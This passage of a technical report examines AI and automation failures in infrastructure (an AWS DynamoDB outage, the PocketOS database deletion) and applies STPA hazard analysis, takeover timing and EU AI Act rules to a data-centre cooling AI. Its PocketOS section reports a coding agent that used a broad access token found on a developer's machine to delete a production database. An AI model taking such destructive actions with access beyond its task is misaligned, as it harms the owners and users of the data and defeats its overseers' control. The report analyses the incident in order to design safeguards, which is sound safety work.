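| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the system that manages physical servers |
| 05:28 | That system recovers, but a backlog of network settings builds up |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off an automatic mechanism that is removing healthy load balancers |
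| 13:50 | Customers can launch new virtual servers normally |
| 14:20 | AWS declares the event over |

DynamoDB was unavailable for less than three hours of an event that lasted fourteen and a half. Most of the disruption came afterwards, as other automated systems had trouble recovering. The system that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew its lease on each one every few minutes. It could not do so without DynamoDB, and when the database returned, there were so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out before they could finish. The system then queued them again, which added to the load. AWS had no established procedure for this situation.

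Later, new virtual servers came into use before their network settings had arrived, and health checks on the load balancers, which spread traffic between servers, began to fail. The automation relied only on these checks, so it took working machines out of service, put them back when the next check passed, and eventually moved traffic away from whole zones. An AI system that treats a failed sensor reading as a failed machine could make the same mistake in a cooling plant.

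Repeating the version check immediately before writing to the record would have stopped A. Alternatively, blocking the clean-up program from deleting the plan in force would have left DynamoDB with an old list of addresses, which is usually far better than none. More Enactors would not have helped, because spare copies protect against a crash, and here two working copies interfered with each other.

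The outdated check is a particular concern for language-model agents. An agent may read the state of a service, investigate for several minutes and then act on its original reading, although other agents or engineers may have changed the service since. This will happen more often as the number of actors grows and as each one takes longer.

AWS responded by disabling the automated Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and building tests of the server manager's recovery. Internal tools failed along with DynamoDB, which suggests that an AI agent meant to repair an outage needs to run on systems that the outage won't take down.

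### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database in nine seconds. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent had found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage.

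Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway published accounts that agree on how the agent issued the deletion command. The agent found an access token on a developer's machine and used it to call Railway's API, the interface programs use to send the platform instructions. The API carried out the deletion immediately.

| Who or what | Could do | Knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
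| The agent | Use credentials stored on the developer's machine | That credentials did not match; whether it knew the volume held live data is unclear |
| PocketOS staff | Create and store tokens, and choose what the agent could reach | That the token was for routine work on web domains |
| Railway's API | Carry out any command that came with a suitable token | That the token was valid, but not who was using it or why |
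| Railway's staff | Recover data from off-site back-ups | Nothing until Crane contacted them, within ten minutes |

Crane (2026), in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known the token could delete live data. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that this option was not obvious to someone creating a token. PocketOS believed the token was harmless, so keeping it made sense, as did the Comair crew's decision to follow their chart.

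Crane also believed that only a three-month-old copy remained, because Railway stored the recent back-ups in the volume that the agent deleted. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the back-ups look unavailable on screen, but Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data. The outage still lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor.

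The agent's reasons are the least certain part of the incident. The Verge warns that some details come from the chatbot's own account of what it did. A language model can produce a plausible explanation or confession that does not match what led to the action. Investigators should rely on the recorded commands and the information the agent received before it acted.

Crane complains that the API had no confirmation step, such as typing the word DELETE. The replay suggests that this would have achieved little, since an agent that has decided to delete a volume can type the word itself. A confirmation helps only if it has to come from a person. A narrower token would have worked, because the API would have refused the command. A delay would also have worked, because Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes. Railway kept volumes deleted through its website recoverable for 48 hours, but this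 delay did not apply to the API, which the agent used.

Railway extended the 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). It has also delayed the deletion of back-ups. Abdelwahab's claim that the problem can't happen again is true only of deletions through the API. An agent with the database's password could still erase the tables inside a volume without deleting the volume. The delay is also useful only if somebody notices the deletion within two days.

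### What incident data cannot show

Past incidents show how failures can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often they do, because many never become public. AWS commits to publishing a summary only after an incident with broad and significant impact on customers. The DynamoDB failure qualified, but the public learned of the Cost Explorer interruption from a newspaper.

Near misses are even harder to find. If an agent tries to delete a database and its permissions block it, the attempt is valuable evidence about the agent, but outsiders will probably never hear of it. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) relays regulators' calls for operators to consider near misses when deciding what to investigate, and to share the lessons widely. Data centre operators have voluntary schemes for this, including the Data Centre Incident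 Reporting Network, set up in 2017 and described in Kao Data's *Why ‘Incident Reporting’ is crucial to the data centre industry*. Voluntary reports are useful for learning about causes, but companies with the most embarrassing failures have the strongest reasons not to contribute.

Published records of data centre incidents often leave out the cause. The Energy Incident Register, a public list compiled from open sources, listed 93 data centre fires and power failures from 2010 to 2026, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло*. UPS systems and battery rooms accounted for 22 and back-up generators for 15, but in 53 cases the reports named no failed equipment. The share involving UPS systems and battery rooms could therefore be anywhere from 24%, if they accounted for none of those 53 cases, to 81%, if they accounted for all of them. This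 makes the figures a poor basis for deciding which equipment most needs protection.

The evidence for a rising trend is no stronger. The register originally listed eight events in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 so far in 2026, which suggests a sharp rise. It later grew to 174 events, but nearly all the additions were from before 2024, raising the count for those years from 46 to 124. The original list had therefore missed most of the older events now in the register. The Uptime Institute has also seen a gradual increase in major fires, but notes that the rapid construction of new data centres may explain part of it.

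The Cost Explorer and PocketOS accounts don't include the number of changes that agents made safely, so they can't show whether agents are more dangerous than engineers, who also delete databases by mistake. Ten harmful deletions would be alarming if agents had made 1,000 changes, but much less so if they had made 100 million. An operator can calculate the failure rate at its own site by logging every action an agent attempts, including the harmless ones.

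First reports can also be wrong. The OECD entry on PocketOS records "significant data loss", but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* later reported that Railway had recovered the data. A count of permanent data losses based on the OECD entry would wrongly include this incident.

Hindsight affects the choice of remedies as well as the search for causes. After an outage, the safeguard that would have prevented it looks worthwhile, but the record doesn't show how often it would have blocked a useful repair. AWS's DNS automation handles hardware failures and adds capacity on ordinary days, and no incident report covers what is lost when it is switched off.

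### What would have changed each outcome

The table applies the replay test to the three cases. None of the safeguards requires a more capable AI model, and two of the three that would have avoided the hazard are limits on permissions. Such limits also block useful work, since an agent that can't delete anything can't clean up unused storage. They are not enough for AWS's DNS automation, which has to change addresses to do its job, so its designers must rely on checks at the moment of each change. Railway's off-site back-ups, the only safeguard in the table that was in place at the time, saved the data but did not prevent a long outage.

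| Case | Avoid | Mitigate | Contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | A role for the agent that cannot delete the live environment | A second person's approval of the deletion itself | A tested copy of the environment, ready to restore |
| DynamoDB, October 2025 | A clean-up program that cannot delete the plan in force | A repeat of the version check immediately before each change | A limit on how much capacity health checks can remove, and a rehearsed recovery procedure |
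| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token that works only for web domains | A 48-hour delay on every route to deletion | Off-site back-ups that the customer can see and restore quickly |

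## Writing requirements to avoid, mitigate or contain harm

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks for missing safeguards in a design before anyone switches the system on, while its companion method, CAST, finds them by replaying an outage after the damage. STPA produces requirements for what each part of the system must or must not do. A requirement is useful only if a test could show the system breaking it. "The AI must keep the room safe" can't be tested because it doesn't define "safe".

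Like CAST, STPA covers accidents in which nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew this would happen, but the software's requirements left it out, so the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, likewise warn that hazards come from gaps in a specification as well as from broken parts.

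The example in this section is an AI that can raise the chilled-water setpoint of a room whose servers give off 1 megawatt (MW) of heat. Each extra degree saves about 3.5% of the chiller's power, according to an estimate cited in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* (Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, 2013), a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric. An AI rewarded for saving energy will therefore tend to raise the setpoint. The air entering the servers is 5°C warmer than the water and should not exceed 32°C, the industry-guideline limit used in the paper. The other numbers for this room are illustrative.

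### Losses and hazards

The analysis starts with losses, which are outcomes that the people affected refuse to accept. The losses here are injury to people who depend on the room's services, damage to servers, and interruption of a service.

Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas judge a state by what it would lead to if outside conditions were at their worst, so a room can be in a hazardous state while everything appears normal. The example has two hazards:

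- Overheating: air enters the servers at more than 32°C.
- Too little margin: the room is so warm that it would overheat before back-up cooling could take effect.

A room with too little thermal margin can run for months without trouble until the power fails. The operator can't prevent grid failures but can control how warm the room is when one happens.

The handbook advises listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and leaving out causes such as "chiller failure", because naming a cause this early makes it easy to overlook others. It also gives two patterns for turning a hazard into a constraint:

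- [System] must [condition], with a link to the hazard. For example, "The room must stay below 32°C for at least TBD minutes after cooling stops."
- If [hazard] occurs, then [action that prevents or limits the loss]. For example, "If the room passes 32°C, then the servers must shut down before they are damaged."

"TBD" means "to be determined". A constraint can't become a testable requirement until an engineer has replaced it with a number.

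### The control structure

The analyst then draws the control structure, the same kind of diagram that CAST uses. The example has three levels:

- The plant manager sets the AI's limits and can switch it off, relying on alarms and reports.
- The AI sends a setpoint to the building control system, relying on water and air temperatures, server load and the weather forecast.
- The building control system runs the chillers, pumps and valves, relying on its own sensors.

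Drawing the diagram can immediately expose a flaw. In this room, IT staff decide how hard the servers work, and so how much heat they produce, but the AI receives no notice of a large job due to start in ten minutes. It will detect the job only when the load rises.

An arrow in the diagram means that a command can be sent, but the equipment may not act on it. For example, a chiller may not respond to the AI's setpoint if a technician has put it under manual control.

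### Unsafe control actions

The analyst considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete. The table shows them for the command to raise the setpoint.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It does not raise the setpoint in extreme heat, when the chillers are close to tripping and warmer water would ease their load | Must raise the setpoint, within its permitted range, when the chillers come within TBD of their pressure limit |
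| Wrongly given | It raises the setpoint while the standby chiller is out for repair | Must not raise the setpoint unless the standby chiller is available |
| Mistimed | It raises the setpoint for the night before the evening's work has finished | Must not raise the setpoint until server load has been below TBD for TBD minutes |
| Wrong duration | It keeps the setpoint high after server load has risen again | Must lower the setpoint within TBD minutes of load passing TBD |

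Each entry includes a context because raising the setpoint is usually harmless. The context must be the true state of the plant, such as a standby chiller being out for repair, not the AI's estimate of that state. Commands with a numeric value also need a check for values that are too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

An analyst should keep an entry even if a safeguard already covers it, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the safeguard may also fail.

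The claim of completeness applies only to the four types. An analyst who doesn't know that the standby chiller is sometimes out for repair will fill in all four rows and still miss that context.

### Causes

The last step is to ask why each unsafe action might happen. The AI may receive a wrong reading, for instance from a failed sensor that repeats its last value. Its model of the room may be out of date because staff have installed denser racks since its training. Its reward may give too much weight to saving energy. The analyst also has to consider safe commands that have no effect, such as an order for colder water that never reaches the chiller.

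Google has found that engineers tend to understand the commands a system sends better than the information it receives. In a 2024 article for USENIX, a computing association, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google describe a program much like the setpoint AI. It monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its allowance. The safety requirement is that the program must not cut a quota below what the service needs. Engineers had worked hard on the program's calculations but had paid less attention to the complicated usage figures it received. If those figures were too low, the program would cut the quota too far even though it was working correctly.

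In 2021, a program received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below the service's real use. The system held the change for several weeks so that engineers could object, but it never notified them. The cut then took effect and caused a major outage.

Google reports that each STPA analysis takes engineer-weeks of work and that its analyses have found hundreds of scenarios before they caused outages. It does not report how many of them an ordinary design review would have caught. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA found everything older methods found, and more, in every comparison, at lower cost, but they are promoting their own method. STPA takes little enough work that an operator can compare it with its own design reviews. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends a pilot in which one or two people study a single narrow problem.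 Someone who already works in system safety can learn the method in a few weeks.

### How long the room lasts without cooling

To replace the TBD in the first constraint, the engineer needs to know how fast the room warms when cooling stops and batteries keep the servers running. A simple estimate is

warming rate = P / (m × c)

where P is the heat entering the room, m is the mass of air and c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram of air by 1°C, about 1,000 joules. The example room holds 5,000 cubic metres of air, which weighs about 6,000 kg. One megawatt is a million joules a second, so the air warms by 1,000,000 / (6,000 × 1,000) = 0.17°C a second, or about 10°C a minute.

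In practice, the servers, racks, walls and floor absorb some of the heat. If they raise the room's heat capacity to ten times that of its air alone, the room warms by about 1°C a minute. With water at 20°C, the air starts at 25°C, which leaves a margin of 7°C, or about seven minutes.

This estimate could be far too generous. Lin and colleagues put the maximum rate of temperature rise at 5°C a minute or more, depending on the density and layout of the room. The air also heats fastest at first, before the solid parts absorb much heat. In their simulation of a small, dense room, the average air temperature rose from 28.4°C to 34.7°C in the first minute and by only another 2.6°C in the next four. A 7°C margin would have lasted little more than a minute. In high-density data centres, water temperatures can rise within seconds, according to *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*,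 by the engineering consultancy Cundall.

An operator should therefore measure the warming rate on site. *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis of Data Centers* describes how researchers cut the air cooling in a facility with several aisles of working computers. They tested two cooling setpoints, with the aisles open and enclosed. Using electric heaters in place of servers would put less equipment at risk, though heaters absorb less heat than full racks.

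### A time limit for local takeover

Engineers in the process industries call the seven minutes the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, divides this period into the time taken to reach the trip point, where protection starts to act, and the time left after that.

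Suppose the trip point is 27°C, 2°C above normal, to avoid false alarms. The room takes two minutes to reach it, which leaves five. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time*, a web page for control engineers, gives a rule of thumb that protection should finish its work in half the time allotted to it, because the estimate is so uncertain. The source is informal, but the caution is sensible given how far the warming rate can vary. If cold water needs another 1.5 minutes to reach the cooling coils and take effect, then

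takeover limit = ½ × (7 − 2) − 1.5 = 1 minute

Within that minute, a simple local controller has to detect the problem, take control from the AI and open the valves.

An AI that makes a decision every five minutes can't meet this limit. In the worst case, cooling stops just after a decision. By the next one the room is at 30°C, and by the time cold water takes effect it is at 31.5°C. The room would stay half a degree below 32°C, but only if every reading was correct and every command got through. If the AI missed one cycle, the room would pass 32°C three minutes before the next decision. Such an AI can manage the plant's efficiency but can't be its protection layer.

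A faster AI would not solve the problem, because the AI may have caused the failure or lost its own power or network connection in it. For similar reasons, the layered model reproduced in *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* separates the systems that run a plant from those that protect it.

The calculation also gives the highest water temperature the AI should be allowed to set. With water at 22°C and the trip point still 2°C above normal, the room would have five minutes in total, and the takeover limit would be ½ × (5 − 2) − 1.5 = 0 minutes. At 20°C there is a minute to spare, which makes it a reasonable cap.

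Restarting the chillers would take too long. Lin and colleagues put a typical restart at 10 to 15 minutes, or four to five for fast models. The local controller therefore needs a store of cold water, with pumps and fans on battery power. For chillers that restart in 12 minutes, they calculate that an 800-kilowatt room needs a tank of 14.4 cubic metres and a 1,200-kilowatt room needs one of 26.5 cubic metres, which suggests about 20 cubic metres for the example.

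### Three requirements for the example

The table gives one requirement of each kind. The last column describes a test that the system could fail.

| | Requirement and limit | Measurement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The building control system must never apply a chilled-water setpoint above 20°C, whatever the AI sends | The setpoint in force, from the building control system's own log | Using the AI's account, send 20.1, a blank value and 68 (20°C in Fahrenheit). The system must reject all three and keep the last valid setpoint |
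| Mitigate | If air entering any row reaches 27°C, the local controller must take over and open the cold-water tank within 60 seconds, then keep the air below 32°C for 15 minutes | Time from the sensor reading to the valve opening, and air temperature at every row | Stop the chillers with 1 MW of heat in the room. Do this once with the AI disconnected and once with it still asking for warmer water |
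| Contain | If two sensors in a row read above 32°C for 30 seconds, that row's servers must shut down within two minutes, and its critical services must be running at another site within 15 minutes | The row's power draw, and trial transactions at the other site | Feed false readings of 33°C to one row twice a year. Other rows must keep running, and the services must move in time |

The avoidance requirement applies to the building control system because a limit inside the AI could fail along with the AI. The mitigation test includes an AI that is still sending commands, because two controllers giving opposite commands is a different failure from one that has stopped sending them. Results may also worsen in later tests. Dearden's briefing note on safety systems, *Specifying SIF Response Time*, warns that response times grow as equipment ages, so a new valve that only just meets the 60-second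 limit will eventually miss it.

Each safeguard is also a controller, so the analyst should examine how the safeguard itself could act unsafely. The containment requirement calls for two sensors to agree because one faulty sensor could otherwise shut down a healthy row. At Guy's Hospital in 2022, pressure switches that protected individual cooling units left the whole room without enough cooling.

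### Why avoidance comes first and containment is still necessary

Avoidance comes first because it depends on the fewest things going right. The setpoint cap works even if nobody detects a problem or reacts in time, and engineers can test it in minutes without heating the room. The takeover needs a full tank and working sensors, valves, batteries and pumps, all at the same time.

If the AI could otherwise have run the water at 22°C all year, the cap gives up a saving of about 7% of the chillers' power. For chillers that draw 200 kilowatts, that is 14 kilowatts, or roughly 120 megawatt-hours a year. An operator can weigh that energy against the two minutes of extra margin.

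How much time those two degrees gain depends on the room. *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures*, from Upsite, a company that sells airflow products, argues that higher ceilings, more metal in the room, enclosed aisles and lower density slow the warming more than cooler supply air does. The arithmetic supports this for rooms that warm quickly, since 2°C gains two minutes at 1°C a minute but only 12 seconds at 10°C a minute. In a dense room, money spent on keeping pumps and fans running through a power cut would probably achieve more than a stricter cap.

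Some avoidance requirements sacrifice too much benefit or create a new hazard. Forbidding the AI to change the setpoint at all, for example, would remove the savings and stop it from cooling the room before a busy period. Limits on the AI also cannot prevent a grid failure, so the operator needs to mitigate the hazards that remain.

Containment is necessary because mitigation sometimes fails. Suppose cooling stops twice a year in each room and the takeover works 99 times out of 100. One room would overheat about once in 50 years, but an operator with 50 rooms should expect one to overheat about once a year. Containment also covers mistakes in the analysis, such as a warming rate that nobody measured. However, the other site must not share the hazard the way the London hospitals' two data centres did in 2022.

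### Using AI to do the hazard analysis

STPA is repetitive, and a large site has hundreds of commands to analyse. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that language models can make hazard analysis practical for software teams with little safety training. That would help data centre operators, many of whom have no safety engineer.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler et al., 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, ten of them on STPA. The models quickly produced useful suggestions, but they also missed rare hazards, repeated themselves and proposed weak remedies. Many of the tests used published examples, which the models may have seen in training, so they could perform worse on a private site. In a 2024 study of STPA with ChatGPT-4, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions.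 Current models are much more capable, so the share is probably lower now.

Better software around the model can prevent some omissions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and one of four types of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This guarantees that the model considers all four types, but not that its answers are right. The tool also checks for vague constraints and unverified citations of safety standards, since models sometimes cite standards that don't exist. It listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, which an engineer still has to judge.

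Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI draft can narrow what engineers look for, even if everything in it is correct. An engineer who starts from the draft tends to think in its categories and spends more time checking its entries than searching for missing ones. The engineer may also drop a good idea because the AI didn't have it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may then allow less time for the rest of the work. Siddique expresses the effect for one engineer as

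share of hazards found = a + (1 − a) × s × t × h

where a is the share the AI finds alone and h is the share the engineer would find alone with enough time. The factor s is how much of the engineer's ability survives the influence of the draft, and t is how much survives time pressure. With a = 0.65, h = 0.85, s = 0.168 and t = 0.6, the pair find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the 85% the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer makes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing, Siddique's figure is 90%.

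Siddique chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The conclusion depends heavily on two of them. The first is the AI's ability. Siddique states that starting from a draft does no harm once the AI finds 74% of hazards on its own, but the formula gives 84%. A good enough model would pass either threshold, but nobody can confirm that a model has done so on a real system, because there is no complete list of hazards to check its findings against.

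The other is time, because the 90% figure assumes that the engineer making the first list is under no time pressure. Under the same pressure as in the AI-first case, the result falls to about 67%, slightly worse than starting from the draft, so putting the engineer first is worthwhile only if managers protect the time for it.

Some evidence suggests that AI help can do harm. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The consultants were not analysing hazards, but safety engineers also find it hard to tell which tasks are beyond the model.

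For the example room, the plant engineers should write their own list before they see the AI's. They know which sensor reads low and how often the standby chiller is out for repair, information a model won't have unless someone has written it down. The AI can then look for gaps, citing a drawing, log or manual for each suggestion so that an engineer can check it. The operator can also test the model on the site's unpublished incidents by giving it the design from before each incident and checking whether it lists what later went wrong.

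## Laws and standards that apply

Operators derive some requirements from their own hazard analysis and take others from laws and standards, few of which are both specific and compulsory. The main law aimed at AI of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, and its most demanding rules do not apply until December 2027. The other documents in the table are voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or another law requires them.

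| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Law, but not yet applicable | Risk management, human oversight, robustness |
| Joint government guidance on AI in operational technology | Voluntary, published December 2025 | Using AI in systems that control physical equipment |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, with a critical-infrastructure profile in preparation | Managing AI risks across an organisation |
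| IEC 61508 | Voluntary standard that many contracts and regulators rely on | How reliable automatic protection must be |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published report without requirements | Using AI in or near safety functions |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft | Requirements on the same subject |

### When the EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024 and reserved most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III, where point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

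The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments, changed the definition of a safety component. AI now qualifies if it passes either of these tests:

- Purpose: its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Failure: a failure or malfunction would endanger the health and safety of people or property.

AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Legislators made the change because the old wording risked covering systems that posed little danger.

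For point 2 to apply, a member state must also have designated the operator as a "critical entity", according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on draft guidelines from the European Commission. The same AI could therefore be high-risk in one data centre but not in another. That reading could change, since the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

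AI in a hospital that runs its own server room may not be covered by point 2. Recital 55, an explanatory passage of the Act, defines critical digital infrastructure by reference to a list in another directive. That list includes companies that provide cloud and data centre services, but it places hospitals under health, even though a failure in a hospital's server room could affect patients sooner than one in most commercial data centres.

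### A fire-protection controller and a cooling optimiser

An AI that reads smoke and heat sensors and decides when to release fire-suppressing gas is a safety component, because its purpose is to protect people and property. Recital 55 mentions fire alarm control in cloud computing centres, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, puts such a system in scope and rules out the Act's exceptions. An alarm panel that follows fixed rules is not AI under the Act, though ordinary fire regulations still apply to it.

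The chilled-water AI from the earlier example is harder to classify. Its provider designed it to save energy, so it does not pass the purpose test. Whether it passes the failure test depends on the rest of the plant. The Commission excludes AI that forecasts electricity demand because other systems handle the grid's core safety functions, and a maintenance tool for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems work independently of it. By the same reasoning, the cooling AI is probably out of scope if the building control system caps its setpoint at 20°C and a local controller can take over within a minute. Without those safeguards, it could pass the failure test, because one bad setpoint could ruin servers, which are property.

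Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives a close parallel. An AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance counts as a safety component, even if its provider describes it only in terms of efficiency, because a failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. The example concerns the Act's rules for regulated products, but the definition of a safety component is the same.

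The exception for optimisers does not apply where a failure would endanger "health and safety". This wording does not mention property, so it is unclear whether the exception covers a cooling optimiser that could damage only equipment. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that infrastructure does not need in order to function. A data centre needs cooling to function, so a lawyer could argue that its main cooling controller is not a safety component, however dangerous its failure. The argument may not succeed, because the Commission puts AI that adjusts traffic lights in scope.

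An operator can change the answer by giving the AI an additional task. The hazard analysis for the example room proposed requiring the AI to raise the setpoint in extreme heat, before the chillers trip. An AI with that duty is no longer used solely to save energy. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Act Update* that regulators may infer a system's intended use from its marketing and technical documents, and that a contract term forbidding high-risk use will not be decisive. The legal position is simpler if the local controller has the protective duty instead.

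Most language-model agents that manage services will probably fall outside point 2. The Commission excludes AI that handles trouble tickets, optimises a network or predicts its load, and McCann FitzGerald notes that AI used only for cybersecurity is also excluded. The Commission looks for a direct link to physical harm, whereas an agent that deletes a database harms people indirectly, through the loss of a service. The rules would probably not have covered the agents in the Cost Explorer and PocketOS incidents, even if they had been in force.

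### What high-risk status requires

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider, normally the company that develops the AI, must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give users the information they need. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. An STPA analysis with numerical limits would supply much of the evidence that the provider meets these requirements.

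*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The Act does not require a person to approve each action, so a fire controller may still release gas on its own. An accompanying recital, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override, where appropriate. A setpoint cap enforced by the building control system is one example.

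Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must make the system as resilient as possible to faults, for example with a back-up, and state its accuracy in the instructions. A system that keeps learning in use needs protection against training on its own errors. A sensible test for the fire controller would be to disconnect the AI during a simulated fire and check that a conventional panel still releases the gas.

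The Act doesn't define "appropriate" in numbers. European standards bodies were supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows their harmonised standards will be legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Providers therefore still have to decide for themselves how accurate or robust a fire controller should be.

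An operator that buys a high-risk system has lighter duties than the provider, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it. But an operator becomes the provider if it builds its own system or turns an ordinary product into a high-risk one, for example by putting a general-purpose language model in charge of fire suppression. When an operator repurposes a product in this way, the Omnibus requires the original supplier to share documentation and known failures, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The operator should check the supplier's terms first, because it could otherwise take on all of a provider's duties without the information needed to meet them.

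Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028 to comply. According to McCann FitzGerald, an Annex III system already in use before its start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear how much a learned controller could be retrained before losing the exemption.

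Companies that provide or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whether or not the system is high-risk. An operator could meet part of this duty by teaching technicians when the cooling AI is likely to be wrong and how to switch it off.

### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, and it includes building management systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart. It sets out four principles:

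- Understand AI, including its particular risks and the skills staff need.
- Assess whether AI suits the task, and whether an established technology would do.
- Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
- Build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice. Where AI does have control, they suggest safety thresholds or independent sensor readings that bring a person in. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

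The guidance uses the word "limit" rather than "forbid", so an AI that moves a setpoint within a narrow range could be consistent with it. But a person could not intervene in time to protect the example room, where a takeover has to happen within a minute. The advice on fallback is more useful there. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and to explain in their safety procedures how to bypass or replace the AI. They don't specify how fast the fallback should act or how often it may fail, so operators have to work out those numbers.

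Some of the other advice is easy to turn into requirements. Logs should identify the AI separately from any person or ordinary machine account. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. This suits a system that predicts pump failures, but a cloud-based controller needs a route back into the network to change a setpoint, and the operator has to secure that route.

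For wider risk management, the agencies point to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is preparing a version of the framework for critical infrastructure, called a profile. The profile could help operators check that they haven't overlooked a type of risk, but following it would be voluntary, and the framework itself contains no failure rates or response times.

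### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets limits on failure rates for electrical and programmable systems that perform safety functions. These functions automatically bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. Engineers work out how much risk a function must remove, then assign the function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
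|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for functions needed no more than once a year, and the right-hand column is for those needed more often or continuously. A rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour is about one dangerous failure in 114 years.

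Suppose a room loses its cooling once every two years, and the operator will accept overheating once in 1,000 years. There would be 500 cooling failures in that time, so

permitted chance of failure = 1 / 500 = 0.002

which is in the SIL 2 range. The target covers everything from the sensor to the valve. If the sensors account for 0.0005 and the valves and pumps for 0.0012, the controller is left with 0.0003, or one wrong decision in about 3,300 cooling failures. These figures are illustrative, but they show how little error a target of this kind leaves for the decision itself.

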